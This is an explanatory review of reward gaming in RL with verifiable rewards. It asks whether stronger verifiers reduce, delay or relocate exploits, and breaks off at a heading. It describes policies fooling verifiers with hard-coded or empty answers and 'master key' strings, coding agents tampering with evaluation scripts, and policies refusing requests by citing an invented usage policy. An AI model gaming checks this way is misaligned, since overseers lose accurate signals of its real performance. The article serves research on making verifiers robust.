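# Do stronger verifiers delay reward gaming or only relocate it?

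## Verifiers, gaming, and how to tell delay from relocation

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using an automatic check to decide whether each response earns a reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace RLVR's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and report that most open reasoning models now depend on it. The policy is the model being trained. The verifier is whatever turns the policy's response into a reward. It may be a set of software tests, a rule that compares two numbers, or a second language model acting as a judge.

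Every practical verifier accepts some wrong responses, and a policy that happens to produce one earns the same reward as it would for a correct response. A better verifier might reduce this problem, delay it or move it elsewhere, and these outcomes are hard to tell apart.

### One training step

Suppose a policy must write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The verifier runs three tests: (3, 1, 2) must give 2, (5, 9, 7) must give 7, and (10, 4, 8) must give 8. The policy samples eight programs. Five fail at least one test and score 0. Three pass every test and score 1, but only two of them are correct. The third sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item, so for (5, 5, 3) it returns 5 instead of 3.

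The most common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of the eight programs pass, each passing program gets +1.29 and each failing one gets −0.77, and training makes the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less. The flawed program that passed is reinforced exactly as much as the two correct ones. If all eight receive the same reward, each gets 0. If only one passes, it gets +2.65, so a wrong program that is the only one to pass a hard task is reinforced about twice as strongly as it would be in the group with three passes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a known bias of dividing by the standard deviation, which produces larger adjustments on prompts where nearly all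 responses succeed or nearly all fail.

The flawed program is a false positive, a wrong response that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, such as a program that prints "7.0" when the test compares text and expects "7". True reward is the score that an exact or much stronger check would give, and it is not available during training. One accidental false positive does little harm. Gaming, also known as reward hacking, happens when the policy finds a repeatable way to produce false positives (an exploit) and its reward rises as a result while true reward stalls or falls.

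In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. Moya and colleagues call the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong the hacked share, which was about 98% here. If the verifier accepts a fraction p of all responses and never rejects a correct one, and the hacked share is q, then the fraction of correct responses is p(1 − q). Training pushes up p regardless of q.

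### Kinds of verifier

For code, the usual verifier is a fixed test suite like the one above. The policy cannot read hidden tests, so it cannot copy their expected answers into its program. But passing them may still earn reward, so hiding a test is a weaker safeguard than excluding it from the reward. An expanded suite adds many more inputs. The standard example extends HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra inputs with a language model and by mutating existing ones. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports about 764 added tests per problem, and Gupta and Joshi cite drops of up to 28.9% in measured pass rates with the new tests.

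A property-based check tests whether a required relation holds on many generated inputs, so nobody has to work out fixed answers in advance. In the second-largest task, for example, adding another copy of the largest value must not change the result. The sort-based program fails this check almost at once. But a program that always returns 0 passes, so other checks are needed too.

In mathematics, a rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. When answers come in too many forms for rules, an LLM judge (a language model given both the response and the reference answer) can decide whether the response matches. When no reference answer exists, as with medical advice, the judge gets a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or not met. If all the weights are positive, the reward is the weight of the criteria marked as met divided by the total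 weight.

These verifiers tend to make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi cite results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some LLM judges also accept a response that contains only a colon.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

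A verifier can be stronger because it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary responses, checks more of the task's requirements, or stays accurate when a policy is trained against it. Much confusion in the literature comes from measuring one of these and drawing conclusions about another.

Accuracy on ordinary responses is the easiest to measure. Someone labels a fixed set of responses and counts how often the verifier agrees. According to *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, this measure is enough if the verifier only filters data or ranks finished policies, because its errors average out over the set. If the verifier supplies the training reward, the policy in effect searches for inputs with wrong scores, and one rare region of such inputs can ruin the signal.

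Coverage is separate from accuracy, because a verifier can be perfectly accurate on the part of the task it checks and still miss the rest. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model decides cases under written rules and cites its reasons. The rules run as code, so both the decision and the reasons can be checked exactly. A verifier that checks only the decision does no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one (its selection error is 0.504), and making it more accurate on decisions would not fix this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, makes the same distinction for coding agents, separating faithfulness (how much of the user's intent the reward reflects) from robustness (whether the verdicts hold up under optimization).

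A verifier can become easier to game even as it becomes more accurate. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether mathematical answers match a reference. On responses that a rule-based checker had not marked correct, fine-tuning raised the model's precision (the fraction of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the fraction of correct answers that are accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used the model to supply rewards in training by rechecking answers that the rules had rejected. At around 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply and diverged from the verdicts of GPT-4o, which they used as an oracle. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6 on six mathematics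 benchmarks, compared with 57.3 using the original, less accurate judge and 55.0 using rules alone.

The results of a separate attack test were consistent with the training run. Wrong answers that opened with a phrase designed to sway the judge fooled the original model 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned model 35.0% of the time.

A verifier can be both more accurate and more resistant to attack, though accuracy doesn't predict resistance. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against xVerify-3B, a judge that returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning. It was more accurate than their own judge (precision 0.90, recall 0.78), almost none of the attacks worked on it, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout. Attack tests don't perfectly predict gaming during training either. The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of trials,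 yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, resistance depends on both the verifier and the policy, and a verifier that looks safe with one model may not be safe with another.

### Reduction, delay and relocation in data

Suppose we train two copies of one policy under identical settings, except that one trains against a weaker verifier and the other against a stronger one. A much better evaluator scores both copies at regular checkpoints. Three measurements can then help show what effect the stronger verifier had.

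| Outcome | Step at which true reward peaks | Unearned share of new reward | Mix of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Later, or no peak during the run | Lower at every checkpoint | Same kinds, fewer cases |
| Delay | Later, with a similar decline afterwards | Low at first, then climbs as it did under the weaker verifier | Same kinds, appearing later |
| Relocation | Earlier, later or unchanged | Falls when the old exploit closes, then climbs again | Old kind fades and a new kind replaces it |

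The peak in true reward marks the onset of gaming, after which the verifier's reward keeps rising but true reward does not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this comparison on medical questions. On an outside health benchmark, the policy trained with a weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with a strong judge was still improving at the final checkpoint, which fits a reduction in gaming and a delay past the end of the run equally well.

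Mahmoud and colleagues take the rubric criteria that the training judge has begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and measure what fraction of them, by weight, a panel of three other judges unanimously rejects. They call this fraction the exploitation rate. Over the medical run, it rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge, with no upward trend. The lack of a trend is the better evidence that the strong judge reduced gaming rather than delayed it, since a delayed onset ought to show up as a climb. The level is harder to interpret, because a judge that makes random errors will credit some wrong criteria at every checkpoint even if the policy has learned nothing about its weaknesses. A flat 15% to 21% may therefore include little gaming or none.

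Wan and colleagues propose a simpler version that works for any verifier. It divides the policy's gain under a panel it never trained against by its gain under the training verifier. If the training reward rises by 0.30 and the panel's score by 0.06, the ratio is 0.2, and four-fifths of the apparent progress is missing from the panel's score. A negative ratio means the policy got worse while its reward went up. Wan and colleagues also advise reporting both gains, because the ratio is unstable when the training gain is small.

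Neither number can reveal relocation, because both count unearned reward without distinguishing its sources. Detecting relocation requires sorting the exploits by kind. Mahmoud and colleagues did this and found about one-seventh as many wrong credits under the strong judge as under the weak one, in nearly the same proportions. That looks like reduction without relocation, at least at the level of their categories. The Qwen team's results for coding agents look more like relocation. After the team had closed several known leaks in the training environments, agents that tampered with the evaluation scripts passed the tests only 41% of the time, against 60% overall, while agents that searched for a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time. Success was now associated with a different shortcut from the old ones. However, *The Verification Horizon* gives these figures only for the hardened environments,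 and demonstrating relocation would require the same breakdown from before the change. The 72% pass rate may also partly reflect task difficulty, since solutions may be easiest to find for tasks that were already easy.

Delay and relocation can also occur together. When a patch closes the easiest exploit, the policy may need hundreds of steps to find the next one, and true reward keeps rising in the meantime. The reward curves then show a delay, but identifying its cause requires examining the mix of exploits.

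### Why the evaluator must stay outside training

If we add (5, 5, 3) to the tests for the earlier second-largest task, the reward drops because the sort-based program now fails, then recovers after some more training. The policy may have learned to remove duplicates, or it may have learned to check for that particular list and return 3. Both programs score 1, and the training log looks the same for both.

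Moya and colleagues proved this formally. They consider a verifier that never rejects a correct response, and compare a world where every response it accepts is correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the policy's training is identical and leaves the same record, including the gradients. Any alarm computed from that record must therefore go off equally often in both. The result applies to monitors whose only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts. It does not apply to a person who reads the programs and understands the task, but that person is then the outside evaluator.

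An evaluator loses its value as an independent check once its verdicts enter the reward, because it becomes part of the verifier and the next exploit will be one that it misses too.

Detecting gaming requires a judge that is kept out of training, but such a judge isn't always enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, used the small judges as the reward, and kept the larger one for measurement. Policies trained against small judges with a reasoning step scored very well with the large judge by refusing the user's request, citing a made-up usage policy, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The judges' shared ancestry doesn't explain this result, because GPT-4.1, which had no part in training them, also preferred one such policy to a baseline model about 90% of the time in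 creative writing. Comparing gains under the training judge with gains under either outside judge would have made this policy look like a real improvement. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier models are equivalent to about two independent votes.

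## Theory: when a verifier's errors take over training

Scoring every checkpoint of a training run by hand is expensive, so the first systematic measurements of gaming used a model as the outside evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model, a language model that gives each response a numerical score, and treated its scores as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters and picked the better response in 100,000 pairs. The paper used most of those pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the large model's choices. Each smaller model then supplied the reward for training a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

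### The original case for delay

As training went on, the true score rose, levelled off and fell. One formula fitted the runs well:

true score = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps and can be used to track training time. The constants a and b depend on the reward model.

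The slope of this curve is a − b − b log d. Gaming begins where the slope reaches zero, at log d = a/b − 1. The true score peaks there at b times d, then falls back to its starting level at log d = a/b, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of reward model, while b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. A smaller b moves the peak to a larger distance. With made-up numbers, if a is 1, cutting b from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 6.4 and raises the best true score by a quarter. The curves still have the same shape, and they coincide if we divide each one's distances by its peak distance and its scores by its peak score. As long as b is above zero, a better reward model postpones the decline but doesn't remove it.

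The formula also shows how easily a delay in reward gaming can be mistaken for a reduction. Beyond d = 1, the policy with the smaller b has the higher true score at every distance. Any comparison at a fixed step therefore favours the stronger verifier, and its decline shows up only if the run continues past the stronger verifier's peak.

Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. At any given KL divergence, the true score was the same with or without a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. A larger policy did not game sooner. The policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence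 as the one with 1.2 billion, but they tried only these two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and that the curves might not hold for policies that can. Current policies are far more capable than any of the models they used.

Replacing the reward model during training should help more. If a and b stay the same after each replacement and the distances add up, splitting a run into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the true score and puts its peak k times as far out. Gao and colleagues calculated this but left the testing to others.

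*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much further a policy can usefully move when the reward model has more data. In a simplified setting where true scores follow a bell curve, they proved that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks gaming. Multiplying the data by 500 therefore adds only about log 500 = 6.2 units of useful divergence.

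Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best true score grew about as predicted, and growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest reward models, the data could not distinguish √log M from log M. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so the optimizer could only choose among responses that model already gave.

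In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, only the policy trained with the weak judge peaked before the end of training, as Gao's curve would predict. But the curve tracks a single score, so it cannot show whether reward gaming has moved elsewhere.

### Why one false positive is enough

A result by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) bears on whether a verifier could be good enough to prevent the decline entirely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, they call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only in trivial cases: they rank all policies identically, or one of them is constant.

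For example, suppose a policy gives a correct response 50% of the time, an exploit 10% of the time and a rejected response 40% of the time. If 10 percentage points shift from correct responses to the exploit, and 5 more shift from rejected responses, the verifier's reward rises from 0.60 to 0.65 while true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The same kind of shift is possible however obscure the exploit is, because only the probabilities have to change.

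The theorem has exceptions when the policy has only a limited set of options. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, and its owner values all three equally. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no plan that earns more reward leaves fewer rooms clean. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. A check that covers more of the task can be safe where a narrower one is not. However, a language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of responses, which is much closer to the case the theorem covers.

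The theorem shows only that a bad path exists. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about which path training takes, and they describe their definition as conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition, in which a proxy correlates with true reward until optimization breaks the correlation and leaves true reward lower than at the start. To find out whether training takes the bad path, we need to look at the updates.

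### When correct answers lose ground

Moya and colleagues work out these updates for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. A response is correct with probability c, wrong but accepted with probability h, and otherwise rejected. The acceptance rate is p = c + h, and the hacked share of accepted responses is q = h/p. They assume that training follows the exact gradient of p, so the reward never falls.

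Since c = p(1 − q), correct responses gain from rising acceptance and lose from a rising hacked share. Reward goes up while correctness goes down exactly when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 0.60 to 0.64, and the hacked share of accepted responses starts at 0.30. If that share rises to 0.32, the fraction of all responses that are both accepted and correct still increases, from 0.420 to 0.435. If it rises to 0.36, that fraction falls to 0.410. The hacked share can therefore rise for some time before true reward peaks, so measuring it gives an earlier warning than waiting for the peak.

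Whether the share rises depends on how the policy's parameters link different responses. For each group of responses, some direction in parameter space raises the group's log-probability fastest. Call these directions C for correct responses, H for accepted errors and N for rejected responses. The logarithm of h/c then changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(H − C)·(C − N) + q|H − C|²].

The term containing q, which Moya and colleagues call "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the more of them the policy produces, the more strongly training reinforces them.

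The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the features that distinguish correct responses from rejected ones also distinguish accepted errors from correct responses. For example, if correct programs tend to be longer than failing ones, and exploits are longer still, an update that favours length increases the probability of exploits most. If exploits are short, like the failing programs, the same update makes them less likely.

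Moya and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with eight prompts, 48 possible responses to each, and a policy with four shared parameters. Every run began with two-thirds of responses accepted. In one set of runs, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at four times the hacked share, so the break-even share was 25%. A policy that started with a hacked share of 10% improved throughout, one that started at 30% improved and then declined, and one that started at 50% declined from the beginning.

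A stronger verifier can reduce reward gaming rather than only relocate it if it removes enough false positives to bring the hacked share below break-even. The remaining false positives then become less common relative to correct responses without any further patch. However, the break-even point moves as the policy changes, so an early advantage may not last.

Counting false positives isn't enough to locate that point. In another set of runs, Moya and colleagues changed only the features of the rejected responses. Every run started with the same acceptance rate and a hacked share of 30%. When the change made leakage +1, correctness began to fall almost at once. At −1, correctness rose and later fell, and at −3 it rose over the whole range they plotted.

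### Closing the most common exploit

The model is simplest when each response has its own adjustable score, as in a table, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Under plain policy gradient, the score of an accepted response rises at a rate equal to its probability times 1 − p. The log ratio of an exploit to the correct answer therefore changes at the rate

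(1 − p)(p_exploit − p_correct),

and whichever is more common pulls further ahead. Moya and colleagues derive the same expression for a table of three responses.

In this invented example, a policy produces a common exploit with probability 0.30 and a rare one with probability 0.01. We strengthen the verifier so that it rejects the common exploit but still accepts the rare one. The table gives the initial rate at which the most common accepted exploit gains on the correct answer.

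| Starting probability of the correct answer | Verifier accepts both exploits | Verifier rejects the common exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.049; the common exploit wins | −0.150; the correct answer wins |
| 0.001 | +0.206; the common exploit wins | +0.009; the rare exploit wins |

If the policy already solves the task a fifth of the time, gaming dies out after the patch. If it solves the task one time in a thousand, the rare exploit takes over, at first about 23 times more slowly than the common one did, so the patch both delays gaming and relocates it. The verifier improved by the same amount in both rows, and the outcome depended on whether the correct answer was more common than the best surviving exploit. By this reasoning, relocation should be most frequent on tasks that the policy can barely solve.

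An exploit starts slowly but grows faster as it becomes more common. GRPO shortens the delay further because it makes larger adjustments when almost no samples pass the verifier. With large groups of samples, this reduces the factor from 23 to about 5.

A neural network has no separate score for each response. An update that makes one response more probable also affects responses that resemble it, so the more common response no longer necessarily wins. Because of this leakage, once the verifier rejects the common exploit, training may also make a surviving exploit less probable if it works in much the same way, such as another hard-coded answer. An exploit that looks like a correct solution can become more probable along with the correct solutions, even if it starts out very rare. Moya and colleagues did not simulate a patch, but their runs with altered rejected responses fit this account,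 because accepted errors did worst when the rejected responses resembled them most.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion, that verifier errors usually just slow training down. Their analysis uses Youden's index, J, the fraction of correct responses that the verifier accepts minus the fraction of wrong responses it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. For GRPO, they derive that the probability of a wrong response shrinks when J is above zero, stays the same when J is zero and grows when J is below zero. As long as J is positive, more errors change how fast the model learns but not the final result. At J = 0.5, they expect training to need roughly twice as much compute.

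They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping the test verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
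| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The claim that the noisy runs would eventually catch up is an extrapolation, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the results were still far apart.

The bigger problem is that Rad and colleagues rule out gaming by assuming that every wrong response to a prompt has the same chance of passing. The policy then gains nothing by switching from one wrong response to another. An exploit is a wrong response that passes every time. In the illustration above, with the correct answer at 0.001, rejecting the common exploit raises J from 0.69 to 0.99, but the rare exploit still takes over. As it spreads, it makes up a growing share of the wrong responses, and J falls towards zero.

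Their derivation also covers only one prompt at a time, and averaging J over many tasks can hide the ones that go wrong. If J is 0.9 on nine tasks in ten and −0.2 on the tenth, the average is 0.79, yet the theory predicts that the policy will get worse on the tenth. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found such unevenness in real test suites. The weak suites had a positive J, and false positives did not multiply on average, but close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. Similarly, in the planted-error experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), neither J nor the overall error rate was a good guide to how training would go.

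### Correcting errors from outside

Training can also cancel random errors if their rates are known. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used a verifier that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. One correction replaces each reward R with (R − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2), so an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.14. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With this correction, average results on six mathematics benchmarks stayed close to those from error-free rewards.

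Nothing comparable is possible for repeatable errors if the verifier is the only source of information. Moya and colleagues, who proved that no alarm based on the training record can detect false positives, also prove that the record cannot be used to identify them or selectively remove them. For any division of the accepted responses into correct and wrong, swapping all the labels leaves the training record unchanged, as in the earlier proof. A monitor will therefore give a particular accepted response the same verdict under both labellings, and one of those verdicts must be wrong. Likewise, any adjustment that makes exploits rarer under one labelling makes correct responses rarer under the other.

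The argument also covers KL penalties. They limit how far the probability of an exploit can move from its starting value (by at most 0.1 if the divergence is 0.02), but they don't determine whether it rises or falls. Knowledge of the task can break the tie by ruling out one of the labellings.

Moya and colleagues get that knowledge from audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. They use the errors found to estimate which parameter change would make exploits more probable, and add a step in the opposite direction to each training update. Before adding the step, they remove the part that would change the acceptance rate, so any probability the step takes from exploits goes to correct responses. If auditors check a random quarter of accepted responses, each error they find counts four times, which keeps the estimate right on average but makes it noisier.

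They tried the correction on their digit-replacement task. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% rejected responses. The correction raised the share of correct test responses from 2.2% under ordinary GRPO to 97.2% when auditors checked every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

These numbers are striking, but they come from a task with one exploit, which the experimenters planted, and from audits that made no mistakes. The mathematical guarantee requires the audits to cover every exploit the policy uses, although partial coverage can be enough if the known exploits resemble the unknown ones. Random audits have an advantage over patches when exploits relocate, because nobody has to guess what the next exploit will look like. But they are slow to find rare exploits, since one that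 accounts for 1% of accepted responses turns up about once in every 100 audits.

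## LLM judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which an LLM judge failed even though it had the reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times larger, judged its responses. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model responded with only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Most of its other responses were sentences such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of all these responses correct.

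### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues call such empty responses master keys, because a single one can earn a reward on almost any question. They tested ten: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used each key as the entire response to 18,252 questions from five test sets, so a reliable judge would reject it every time. Three of the sets cover mathematics (GSM8K has school problems, MATH has harder ones and AIME has competition problems), and the other two mix many subjects.

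The table compares how often each judge accepts the keys with its accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges assess ordinary responses. Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models built for checking answers, and the two Master-RM models are the repaired judges described below.

| Judge | Master keys accepted, on average | Highest rate for one key on one test set | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
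|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% |
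| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B, Claude 4 Sonnet and Multi-sub RM are within a point of each other in accuracy on ordinary responses, but they accept master keys at rates ranging from 67% to 1%. Their accuracy scores don't reveal this difference.

Acceptance rates also vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% of the keys on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. For training, the highest rate matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one key that works. General-Verifier almost never accepted "Solution", but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems.

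### Larger judges, written reasoning and votes

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest judge, at 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest keys, but it agreed with human labels barely more often than chance. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the question themselves and accept a response when their own answer matches the reference, largely ignoring the response itself. Removing the question from the judge's prompt gave this idea some support, as Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On one of the mixed-subject sets, however, it fell only from 62% to 50%. Outside mathematics, a judge also often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

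They also had judges write out their reasoning before deciding, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 13% to 88%. If judges confuse their own solution with the response, asking them to reason could make this worse, especially on problems they find easy. The two Llama judges mostly improved, so the effect also depends on the model.

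Voting helps only when the judge is usually right about the response in question. If the judge accepts an empty response 70% of the time, a majority vote over five independent verdicts will accept it 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues tested written reasoning and voting only in combination, so their results cannot show how much each contributed.

### What the repair fixed

To build Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They then had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it wrong. These sentences typically state only what the solution needs to find. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples. The training data contained none of the ten master keys, yet the resulting judges accepted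 almost none of them and remained accurate on ordinary responses.

The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM starts from the same model as Master-RM-7B but was trained on only the original 160,000 examples. It accepted 1.1% of the keys, compared with 12.6% for the untuned model, although it also used a different prompt. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining false acceptances. On one mixed-subject set, for example, they cut acceptance of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%.

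The test is also easier than it looks, because the key "Let's solve this problem step by step." closely resembles the opening sentences that the judge was trained to reject. The punctuation keys are less similar, so the judge did generalise to some extent, but all ten keys are exploits of older judges. Zhao and colleagues report no policy trained against Master-RM, so they show that it resists known exploits but not which new exploits a policy might find if trained against it.

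Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched automatically for new short strings that fool general-purpose models, then tried them on Master-RM. At least one string worked on about 9% of GSM8K and 10% of MATH questions, where the ten master keys never did. These figures overstate what one exploit could earn, because they count a question if any string in a large pool works on it. None of the strings worked when added to a full but wrong solution. But the search targeted other models, so one aimed at Master-RM itself might find more.

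Li and colleagues also tested training with a different judge, Qwen3-30B, which they hardened by fine-tuning it to reject strings from their search. They trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on MATH problems, using the original and the hardened judge to supply the reward in ten runs each of 500 steps. They called a run collapsed if at least 200 of its 8,000 responses were false positives. Five runs collapsed under the original judge and none under the hardened one, and the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. On GSM8K, three runs collapsed under the original judge and none under the hardened one.

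Most false positives under the original judge were completely empty responses, an exploit the policies had found on their own. The hardened judge rejected almost all of these too, so the fix worked on more than the strings used to build it. False positives under the hardened judge also stayed flat through step 500, which is consistent with a reduction in gaming. However, the policy was tiny, and the results would look the same if gaming were only delayed past step 500.

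A judge that resists known strings can still fail when used as a reward. General-Verifier was the most resistant judge in the string search, accepting fewer than 4% of responses on every test set. When Li and colleagues used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed. The policies had learned to write unfinished solutions with no answer, which the string search had not tested. The judge made up an answer while reading them and then approved it.

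### Accurate judges that fail in training

Rule-based checkers don't accept colons, but they reject some correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three of these checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. The rejection rate rises as policies improve, because stronger models solve harder problems whose answers take more varied forms. On general science questions, the checkers rejected more than 40% of correct answers.

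This is why Huang and colleagues had a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. General-Verifier found 86% of the correct ones, compared with 49% for their original 1.5-billion-parameter judge. But the policy trained with General-Verifier scored slightly lower on the benchmarks (57.0 compared with 57.3).

The full attack test, which paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of fake answer, does not fully explain why training against the fine-tuned version of that judge collapsed. Fine-tuning raised acceptance of empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%, and of text that imitates a grader's verdict from 5.3% to 16.1%. But it lowered acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, and gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy later used.

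Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. Huang and colleagues included the question in the fine-tuned judge's prompt but not in the original judge's. Zhao and colleagues found in their tests that including the question made judges easier to fool.

xVerify probably resists attack more because of its training than because it gives verdicts without written reasoning. Huang and colleagues concluded from its resistance that judges are more robust when they don't write out their reasoning, but Qwen2.5-72B also gave only yes-or-no verdicts and accepted two-thirds of the master keys.

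### Which exploit a policy finds first

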